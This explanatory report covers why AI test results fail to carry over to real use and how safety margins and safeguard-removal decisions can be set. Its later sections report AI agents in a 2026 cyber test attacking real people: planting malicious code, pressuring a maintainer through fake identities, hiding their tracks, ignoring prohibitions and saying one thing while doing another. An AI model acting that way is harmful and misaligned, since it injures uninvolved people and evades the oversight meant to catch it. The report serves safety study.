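D measures how well models of the kind in question can distinguish test inputs from live inputs. Two such models may disagree with each other more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and D is the largest difference between those two frequencies across all pairs. The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and live error that a single model of that kind could achieve. It is large when the same inputs need different answers in testing and in live use, since no model can then be right in both.

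With a test error of 1 percent, D at 4 percent and λ at 1 percent, the live error can be at most 6 percent. Developers can rarely do this calculation for real systems. They can estimate D from live inputs alone, but to estimate λ they need the right answers for those inputs, which they usually lack. Large neural networks are also so flexible that some pair of them will probably agree on the test inputs and disagree on nearly all the live ones. D is then close to 100 percent, and the formula puts no useful limit on the live error. The formula still helps to distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the right answers, either of which can make a model do worse in a new place.

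### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Both things changed for a model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

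Epic's own studies of its sepsis prediction model at three sites found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 when outside researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis.

The outside researchers tested Epic's tool on different patients and also defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the outside researchers used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

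Later studies confirmed that the first version often did badly, though not everywhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

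The second version's results are much more encouraging. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems and measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits, so easier patients alone don't explain the improvement.

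But all four health systems had adjusted the new model to their own past patients before using it, so the study can't show how well the model would work at a new site without that step. Even after the adjustment, an alarm setting that suited one system could be wrong for another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to sound the alarm at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more cases, even though the model ranks patients fairly well in both places.

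### Medical chatbots in the hands of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of user rather than the change of hospital in the sepsis studies. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

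The team first gave the full scenarios to three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. The team then recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned each to use either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a web search.

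People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were clearly worse than the control group at naming a condition and no better at choosing the right action.

Information was lost in both directions. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all the conversations, depending on the model, but people often left it out of their final answer. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

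More testing of the usual sort wouldn't have revealed the problem. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model. When language models played the patients in place of the human participants, they named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on a given scenario didn't predict how people would do on it.

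Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 from participants who were acting out illnesses. Newer models may generate better questions, but one of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

There is also evidence that tests can make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently a patient needs care. The models were right 63.6 percent of the time in an exam format and 70.1 percent when the question read like a message from a patient. But the researchers supplied those messages, so the result doesn't show how accurate the models would be when real patients decide what to mention.

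### Long conversations

Developers have mostly tested language models on single, complete requests, although people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the difference by splitting 600 test instructions into pieces. A maths problem about making snowballs, for instance, became an opening question followed by separate messages about how many a boy makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

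In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording wasn't the main cause of the drop.

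The models became far less consistent in conversation but lost little of their ability. Across ten runs of each task, the best runs got only about 16 percent worse, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full answer too early and then stick to it. In a smaller experiment with two models, the problem appeared in conversations of only two messages.

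These conversations were artificial, and few people reveal exactly one fact at a time. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably harder, because their simulated user always supplied all the necessary information eventually and never changed the subject.

Newer models still have the problem, though its size varies a lot. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates users who add details, change their minds and switch tasks, but always end with a request that has a known right answer. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99 percent to 80.5 percent on school maths problems. On programming tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 86 to 84 percent, a difference of one task out of 50. GPT 5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero on the same tasks, but this reflects the test as much as the model, which tended to use up its allowance of 100 tool calls per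 message.

Systems that look up documents before answering also lose accuracy when a question arrives in pieces. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten language models with seven search methods and found that answers were on average 11.7 percent worse. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points.

Results on real patients' questions show a similar pattern, but they are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on patients' first questions to 59.0 on their next questions. Follow-up questions may be more difficult, so the drop can't be attributed to the conversation alone.

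Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user wants. Developers can reduce the problem through training, whatever its cause. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer in conversation as they would answer a complete request. The models then reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

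Most of these studies measured whether answers were correct, but how well safeguards work may also depend on the length of a conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

### When good results do carry over

Models often still work when conditions change. The second sepsis model matched its developer's figures at hospitals the developer hadn't reported on, and one of the models that Tack and colleagues tested on programming, DeepSeek V3.2, showed no drop in performance.

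Performance on new data can be predictable. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) compared many image models on familiar test data and on new data, such as photographs that other researchers had collected. Most models did worse on the new data, but their accuracies on the two data sets fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other on a suitable scale. A developer who knows the line can estimate a new model's accuracy on the second data set from its accuracy on the first.

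Plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on the tested data requires correct answers for both. Baek and colleagues found a partial way around this in *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). When the accuracies follow a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled new data.

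This is good evidence that performance outside the tested scope isn't arbitrary. But the pattern has exceptions, and they can't always be predicted. Miller and colleagues found only a weak relationship for some kinds of artificial image noise and for finding tumours in tissue samples from different hospitals. Bean and colleagues found almost no relationship between exam scores and results with real users.

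These methods also predict average accuracy, which may be the wrong quantity for a safety decision. Suppose a developer correctly predicts that a model will be right on 95 percent of new inputs. The prediction would be equally accurate whether the errors were all harmless or included one dangerous answer per 1,000 inputs.

### Unknown risk and known danger

An untested use may therefore be about as safe as the tested ones or much less safe, whereas a use that has failed its tests is a known danger. The clinic tested its assistant in Vietnamese, so it knows that the drafts are bad.

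The clinic has no such result for Polish patients who write through a translation app. The failure rate might be as low as it is for messages written in English, or 100 times higher. Experience with other languages may justify a guess, which is better than nothing if the clinic has to plan before it has test results. But the clinic shouldn't record that guess as a measured rate, or treat the lack of reported failures as evidence if nobody has looked for them.

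The clinic can resolve this uncertainty with a fairly small test. If it runs 300 representative translated messages through the assistant and finds no dangerous errors, it can conclude that the failure rate is probably no higher than about 1 percent. That may be good enough for appointment times, where a mistake means a wasted trip. It would be far too high for drug doses, and the clinic would need many more tests before using the assistant for those.

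## Choosing a safety margin

Tests show where a system works and sometimes where it begins to fail. Its users still have to decide how close to that point to let it run.

A white paper from the University of York illustrates the choice of a safety margin with a drone that must stay some distance from stall, the condition in which a wing loses much of its lift. Stall is one edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. The others are maximum altitude and top speed, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022).

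Suppose, with invented figures, that a small winged drone stalls at 12 metres per second in level flight. Its speed sensor may read 1 metre per second too high, and a gust from behind may take away another 2. The stall speed also rises with weight and in turns:

stall speed = 12 × √(weight ratio ÷ cosine of the bank angle)

The drone stalls at 14.1 metres per second when it banks at 30 degrees with a parcel that makes it 20 percent heavier. Allowing for the sensor and the gust, the operator should fly at a little over 17 metres per second, which is more than 40 percent above the original figure. The operator might accept a lower speed over an empty field, where a stall would destroy only the drone, but even 17 might be too slow over a crowd.

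The same considerations apply to an AI system. Test results contain measurement error because graders miss some failures and samples are small. Use varies by day and by user. Conditions change between tests as customers find new uses and developers release new versions. The worse a failure would be, the larger the safety margin should be.

### The reliability index

Adding up every worst case, as the drone's operator did, is simple but can be wasteful, because the worst cases rarely coincide. Structural engineers who treat load and strength as distributions have a more economical measure, the reliability index. It divides the average gap between what a system can tolerate and what use demands of it by the standard deviation of that gap, a measure of how widely the gap varies:

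β = (mean tolerance − mean demand) ÷ standard deviation of the gap

A hypothetical company runs a public chatbot for health questions. Its safeguard against dangerous advice weakens as conversations get longer, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged in its own products. The company tests many kinds of conversation and records the turn at which the safeguard's failure rate becomes unacceptable for each kind. This limit averages 60 turns, with a standard deviation of 12. Real sessions average 25 turns, with a standard deviation of 10.

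The average gap is 60 − 25 = 35 turns. If session length is independent of how long the safeguard lasts, the standard deviation of the gap is √(12² + 10²), or 15.62, and the index is 35 ÷ 15.62 = 2.24. If both quantities are also normally distributed, about 1.3 percent of sessions, or one in 80, continue past the point where the safeguard stops being good enough.

A safety factor based on averages does not account for variation in tolerance and demand. Here the average tolerance is 2.4 times the average demand. If both standard deviations doubled, the factor would still be 2.4, but the index would fall to 1.12 and about 13 percent of sessions would cross the limit.

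The calculation also depends on session length and tolerance being unrelated, which may not be true for a health chatbot. People in distress may talk for longer and also raise the subjects on which the safeguard fails soonest. With a correlation of −0.5 between session length and tolerance, the share of sessions over the limit rises from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

### What a few very long sessions do

Session lengths rarely follow a bell curve. Most people ask a few questions and leave, while a few keep the same conversation open for days. Suppose that 95 percent of the company's sessions are as described above, but the other 5 percent average 100 turns, with a standard deviation of 20. The average rises only from 25 turns to just under 29, but the share of sessions over the limit rises to about 6 percent, nearly five times the earlier figure. Four in five of the sessions over the limit come from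 the longer group.

Recalculating the index from the combined data gives 1.36, which on a bell curve would mean that 8.7 percent of sessions cross the limit. That figure is too high because one average and one standard deviation can't describe two such different groups of users. The company should calculate the risk for each group separately. It can get session lengths from its own logs with almost no effort.

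If the company knows nothing about the shape of the distributions, it can fall back on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any shape:

share over the limit ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + β²)

| Reliability index | Share over the limit, if normal | Highest possible share, any shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 1.3 percent | 16.6 percent |
| 3.09 | 0.1 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 4.75 | 1 in a million | 4.2 percent |

The gap between the two columns widens as the index rises. At an index of 2.24, assuming a bell curve could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 13, and at 4.75 by a factor of about 40,000. An index can therefore support a claim about one session in 100 much better than a claim about one in a million, which depends almost entirely on rare sessions that the company may never have observed.

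Controlling the demand is often easier than modeling it. If the chatbot ends every session at 40 turns, the share over the limit falls from 6 percent to about 1 percent, even with the unusually talkative users, but the cap interrupts roughly one session in nine. NASA made a similar tradeoff with its spacecraft.

The right cap depends on how bad a failure would be. For a chatbot that recommends exercises for a stiff neck, it may be acceptable for 1 percent of sessions to go over the limit. If the safeguard prevents advice that could kill someone, the company might want no more than one session in 1,000 over the limit. A cap of 23 turns would achieve that however long people wanted to talk, provided tolerance follows a bell curve and is unrelated to session length. But it would also cut off more than half of ordinary sessions, and some of those people would turn to a chatbot with no safeguard.

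### Margins in the rules for the most advanced models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy that sets out which protective measures a dangerous capability requires. Here the quantity of interest is how close a model is to having such a capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, rather than the length of a session.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, now calls for a safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may show where worldwide expectations are heading. The chapter covers obligations on the developers of certain models, and the experts who led the drafting gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

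Under the Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer divides each serious risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined at least partly by what a model can do, and at least one must be above the tier the model has reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

That margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. First, the model may become more capable after the assessment. Second, the assessment may have been wrong, for instance because the tests failed to draw out everything the model can do. The developer should therefore consider how accurate similar assessments were in the past. Third, someone may get round the safeguards or switch them off. Before release, the developer must describe its margins to the EU's AI Office, along with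 the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

The Code sets no figure comparable to the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft. That is reasonable, because the aircraft factor was based on years of flying, and there is no such record for models that might help people build weapons. The developer therefore chooses the scale, the tiers and the margin. It could satisfy the wording with a margin that an outsider would consider far too thin, although it would at least have to defend the choice to the AI Office.

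A margin also depends on someone stopping when it runs out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when the science is changing this quickly, but a crane's load chart is a much weaker safeguard if the driver may decide on the day whether it applies.

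Developers sometimes slow down without a fixed rule. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved.

### The elicitation gap

The problem the Code raises, that tests can fail to draw out a model's abilities, is called the elicitation gap. It is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with the best instructions, tools and training. If a model's true ability is closer to a danger threshold than its test score indicates, the safety margin is smaller than it appears.

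Simple changes can open a gap between a model's test results and its performance in use. The triage models described earlier, for example, did better when a question read like a patient's message than in an exam format. Extra attempts can matter much more. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task in a test, so an evaluator who allows one attempt reports 20 percent. Someone who can check the answers and try ten times will solve 1 − 0.8¹⁰ of the tasks, or 89 percent, if the attempts are independent.

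The Code requires evaluators to narrow the gap by adjusting the computing power, tools and instructions they give the model, and by training it further. They must do this at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model would, and their setup must match how customers are expected to use it. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

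Nobody can measure the whole gap directly, because that would require knowing the model's true limit. When a new technique raises the score, it shows only that the gap was at least as large as the increase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and might notice more often that they are being tested.

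Sometimes the tests are too easy to show where a system fails. In June 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. METR couldn't establish the bound, because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. That judgement is sensible, but it isn't a measured margin. Similarly, an engineer whose test rig couldn't break a wing would know that the wing was strong, but would have no failure load to divide by 1.5 to set a safe limit.

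### A margin that depends on what models can't do

METR's work on Anthropic also shows that the source of a margin matters a lot. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) from very low to low. METR responded in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

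Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

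This review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed its text. An earlier METR review also relied partly on evidence other than safeguards. METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, and based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

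If a model can't carry out a long, concealed attack on its developer's computers, a weak monitor does little harm, because there is no such attack to catch. A later model may be able to carry one out, and safety would then depend on the monitor. The model's improvement would have reduced the safety margin, even if the monitor hadn't changed.

The size of the margin therefore has to take account of the speed of improvement. Imagine a scale on which a model becomes dangerous at 100 points. The developer should act at a lower score:

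trigger = 100 − (points gained per month × months until the next test) − allowance for the elicitation gap

With a gain of 2 points a month, four months between tests and an allowance of 5 points, the trigger is 87. If models begin to improve twice as fast, the trigger falls to 79. A model that scores 83 is then too close, though it would have been acceptable at the slower pace.

Something like this doubling has happened. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

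On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The two findings are compatible, since an early warning should come while risk is still low. Together they mean that Anthropic may have used up part of its safety margin without noticing.

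More frequent tests would help if they could still measure the models' capabilities well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The allowances for measurement error and for progress should then both grow, which lowers the trigger. Even a lower trigger may not be enough if capabilities improve suddenly, since the formula assumes steady growth. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

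### False precision

A sceptic could fairly object that all these numbers are guesses that look like measurements. The health chatbot's 1.3 percent depends on an average tolerance of 60 turns. If the true average is 50, the share over the limit is 5.5 percent, and if it is 70, the share is 0.2 percent. These two results differ by a factor of more than 25, so with a possible error of ten turns either way, "1.3" is more precise than the estimate justifies.

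The objection is even stronger for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months. Good scores on behavioural tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Nobody has measured the demand or the tolerance in this case, so a reliability index would be meaningless.

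Verbal ratings have the same problem. Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low" while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A reader can't tell from either rating how much worse things would have to get before the company changed its plans.

The chatbot company is in a better position because it can count its sessions and repeat its tests. It should publish the range of 0.2 to 5.5 percent with the assumptions behind it. Even a range that wide is useful for comparing options. A 40-turn cap lowers the risk whichever value in the range is right, so the company can adopt the cap before narrowing the range.

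### Users who look for the worst input

The index has a more serious weakness against attackers, because it treats session length as random when an attacker can choose it. Without a cap, an attacker can continue well past the 25-turn average to 100 turns, by which point the safeguard has passed its limit in more than 99.9 percent of conversations.

A cap on conversation length helps less against attackers than it does with ordinary users. At 40 turns, the safeguard has passed its limit in 4.8 percent of conversations. An attacker who starts 20 separate conversations therefore has a 62 percent chance of getting past the safeguard's limit at least once, and one who starts 100 has a 99 percent chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from failed attempts will do better.

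An average-case margin is evidence about accidents, and an operator whose users are all trained staff may need little more. A public service also needs a margin measured by the effort an attack takes. The Code requires developers to test their safeguards under deliberate attack. For protection against model theft, it describes one class of outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with a budget of up to one million euros.

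An operator can use that method on a smaller scale. It might pay skilled testers to attack the chatbot for 200 hours, record how long the first success takes, and compare that with the time a realistic attacker would spend. If the testers need 150 hours and the operator expects attackers to give up after ten, the margin is a factor of 15. That margin disappears if someone publishes an attack that works in five minutes, because other attackers can then copy it instead of finding their own.

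## Deciding whether safeguards may be removed

People who ask to remove a safeguard usually have a sensible reason. For example, a filter keeps blocking a pharmacist's questions about overdoses, or a security team can't get a model to analyse malware found on the team's own network. Someone then has to decide whether to remove the safeguard.

Deciding whether safeguards may be removed involves two separate questions: whether the altered system is still the one that evaluators tested, and whether the proposed use is lawful once nothing in the software prevents it. A developer's agreement to remove a filter doesn't answer either question.

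Safeguards are part of the tested configuration, so removing one produces a different system from the one evaluators tested. Some of the test evidence may still apply, and how much depends on what the safeguard did.

### How a published risk depends on a filter

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's assistant answers questions about medicines. The relevant requests are those where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The model gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of them, and a filter stops 95 percent of the harmful answers before anyone sees them. The residual risk, which is the risk that remains with all safeguards working as tested, is

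2% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1%

Without the filter, the risk is 2 percent, or 20 times as high. If the assistant receives 5,000 relevant requests a month, the number of harmful answers that reach people rises from five to 100.

The published figure of 0.1 percent doesn't show how big that jump will be. Another company could reach the same figure with a model that errs on only 0.2 percent of relevant requests and a filter that stops half the errors. If that company removed its filter, its risk would only double. An approver who sees results only for the complete system can't tell these two cases apart, and the better the filter is, the less the approver can infer about the model from a good overall result.

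The missing figure is fairly easy to measure. If the company runs 1,000 relevant requests with the filter off, in a setting where no answer reaches a patient, a 2 percent error rate will produce about 20 harmful answers, which is enough for a rough estimate. Supporting the 0.1 percent figure takes far more work, since it requires about 3,000 tests even if none of them produces a harmful answer.

The jump from 0.1 to 2 percent also holds only if nothing else changes. People may ask different questions once they discover that the filter is gone. If relevant requests double to 10,000 a month and the new ones are risky enough to raise the model's overall error rate to 3 percent, users will receive 300 harmful answers a month instead of the expected 100.

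Removing one safeguard may also change how well the others work. Suppose a pharmacist reads every answer and catches 60 percent of the harmful ones that pass the filter. Of the original five a month, two reach the public. Without the filter, the pharmacist would face 100 harmful answers a month, and the same 60 percent rate would let 40 through. The rate might rise, because the filter had been removing the most obvious errors and people tend to notice things better when they see them often. It might also fall, because the pharmacist would have 20 times as many errors to catch. At 80 percent, 20 harmful answers would get through, and at 30 percent, 70 would. The company can't predict the rate by testing the pharmacist with the filter on.

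The testing needed after removing a safeguard depends on how it is removed. An external filter is a separate program, so switching it off leaves the model unchanged, and earlier tests of the model alone still apply. Trained refusals are part of the model. A developer who wants fewer of them has to retrain it, which changes some of the numbers that also produce its other answers. The effects may extend beyond the intended subject, so the retrained model needs a broad set of tests, not only tests of its refusals.

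Retraining a model for another purpose can also unintentionally weaken a safeguard. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of publicly downloadable models that work with proteins. Developers can safeguard these models by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found this safeguard effective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. An operator who adapts such a model for ordinary research may therefore have to check whether the safeguard is still there.

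### The UK test of July 2026

AISI had also run models with some of their protections off. In July 2026 it was testing how well AI agents could hack by having each one try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber filters, which block hacking and other misuse, and had given the agents access to the open internet. Both steps were common in such tests, because AISI wanted to know the most that the models could do.

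In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, a supply-chain attack that can reach everyone who later installs the software. The model created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

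The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It had no monitor on the test itself.

The missing filters may have contributed to the attack, since cyber filters are meant to catch malicious code. But AISI didn't run the same challenge with the filters on, so we can't compare the nine runs with filtered ones to tell whether the missing filters caused the attack. Filters might also have interrupted the hacking that the exercise required, which is why evaluators switch them off.

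Several other conditions could have contributed. The internet connection gave the agents a way to reach real people, and nobody had told them not to contact people or deceive them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve within its intended scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

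"Safeguards off" also overstates what AISI did, because the models still had whatever training their developers had given them to behave well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the disabled protections were the cyber safeguards used with general-release models such as Claude Fable 5. It adds that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

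The public can't get these models in the configurations AISI tested, as AISI stressed, but some organisations have access to something similar. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 to invited partners for defensive security work without the filters built into Fable 5. Those partners have their own tasks, tools and network controls, so AISI's results don't show how the model behaves for them, but the results are a good reason for the partners to test it.

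Evaluators could easily do a controlled comparison by running a set of simulated challenges with and without the filters and keeping everything else the same. If the true rates of misconduct were 20 percent without filters and 5 percent with them, about 75 independent runs in each condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Tests with the filters off

In a larger follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Every model's cyber filters were off, so this study also had no filtered group for comparison. A simulator with no internet access responded to the models' actions, so the models couldn't harm anyone. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the challenge.

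| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 percent |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 percent |
| Opus 5 | 1 percent |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 percent |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 percent |

All eight models lacked the same kind of safeguard, yet their rates ranged from zero to 60 percent. Permission to run one version without a filter is therefore a poor guide to whether the next version can run without one. Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

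The low rates need some caution because newer Anthropic models reasoned much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour, which could explain part of their improvement. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. It stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks because, when the model didn't complete an attack, its recorded reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The other five models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models held back by obstacles could attack more often where attacking is easier. An operator who removes a network restriction from such a model may be removing what kept it from attacking.

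Written instructions are a common substitute for technical safeguards, and the same study tested something close to one. The researchers returned to the original incident and edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to continue its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

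An explicit prohibition helped a great deal but didn't reliably stop the attacks. With only 25 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. The prohibition might have worked better in the model's main instructions, where an operator would normally put it.

Asking the model whether an action would be acceptable was even less useful as a safeguard. After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. Five of the other six models in this experiment often showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. An approver therefore can't ask the model what it would do instead of testing what the system does.

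Monitoring is another possible replacement, but it has to detect the behaviour in question. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 often described its targets as part of a simulation, on grounds the researchers considered invalid. Anthropic found similar reasoning in a separate incident of its own. Its offline monitor would probably not have flagged that incident, because the reasoning made the model's actions look legitimate.

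Anthropic has disclosed four such incidents from its own cyber evaluations, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models ran without cyber safeguards, as is standard, and that their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents and AISI's to poor operational security as well as to the models' behaviour.

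Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave a simpler diagnosis in Scientific American: "You just don't test without monitoring." The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". These views are compatible, because AISI had a good reason to switch off the filters but needed to put another protection in their place.

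### Technical blocks and legal duties

Whether software blocks an action and whether the law forbids it are independent facts. All four combinations occur, as they might with one AI model and an invented hospital:

| | A filter blocks the request | Nothing blocks the request |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | The hospital's security team wants to test its own network, but the filter mistakes this for an attack | The same team does the same work with the filter off |
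| Unlawful | A criminal asks for help in breaking into the hospital's network, and the filter refuses | A member of the security team uses the unfiltered model to break into another hospital's network |

Removing the filter makes more uses possible but does not change which uses are legal. The security team's work on its own network was already legal, and breaking into another hospital's network is still a crime. Staff may mistake the absence of a refusal for permission, especially if they have come to rely on the software's refusals to know where the limits are.

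The developer's terms are also separate from the law. In the AISI incident, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. A use can break a contract without breaking the law, and a contract can't make an illegal use legal.

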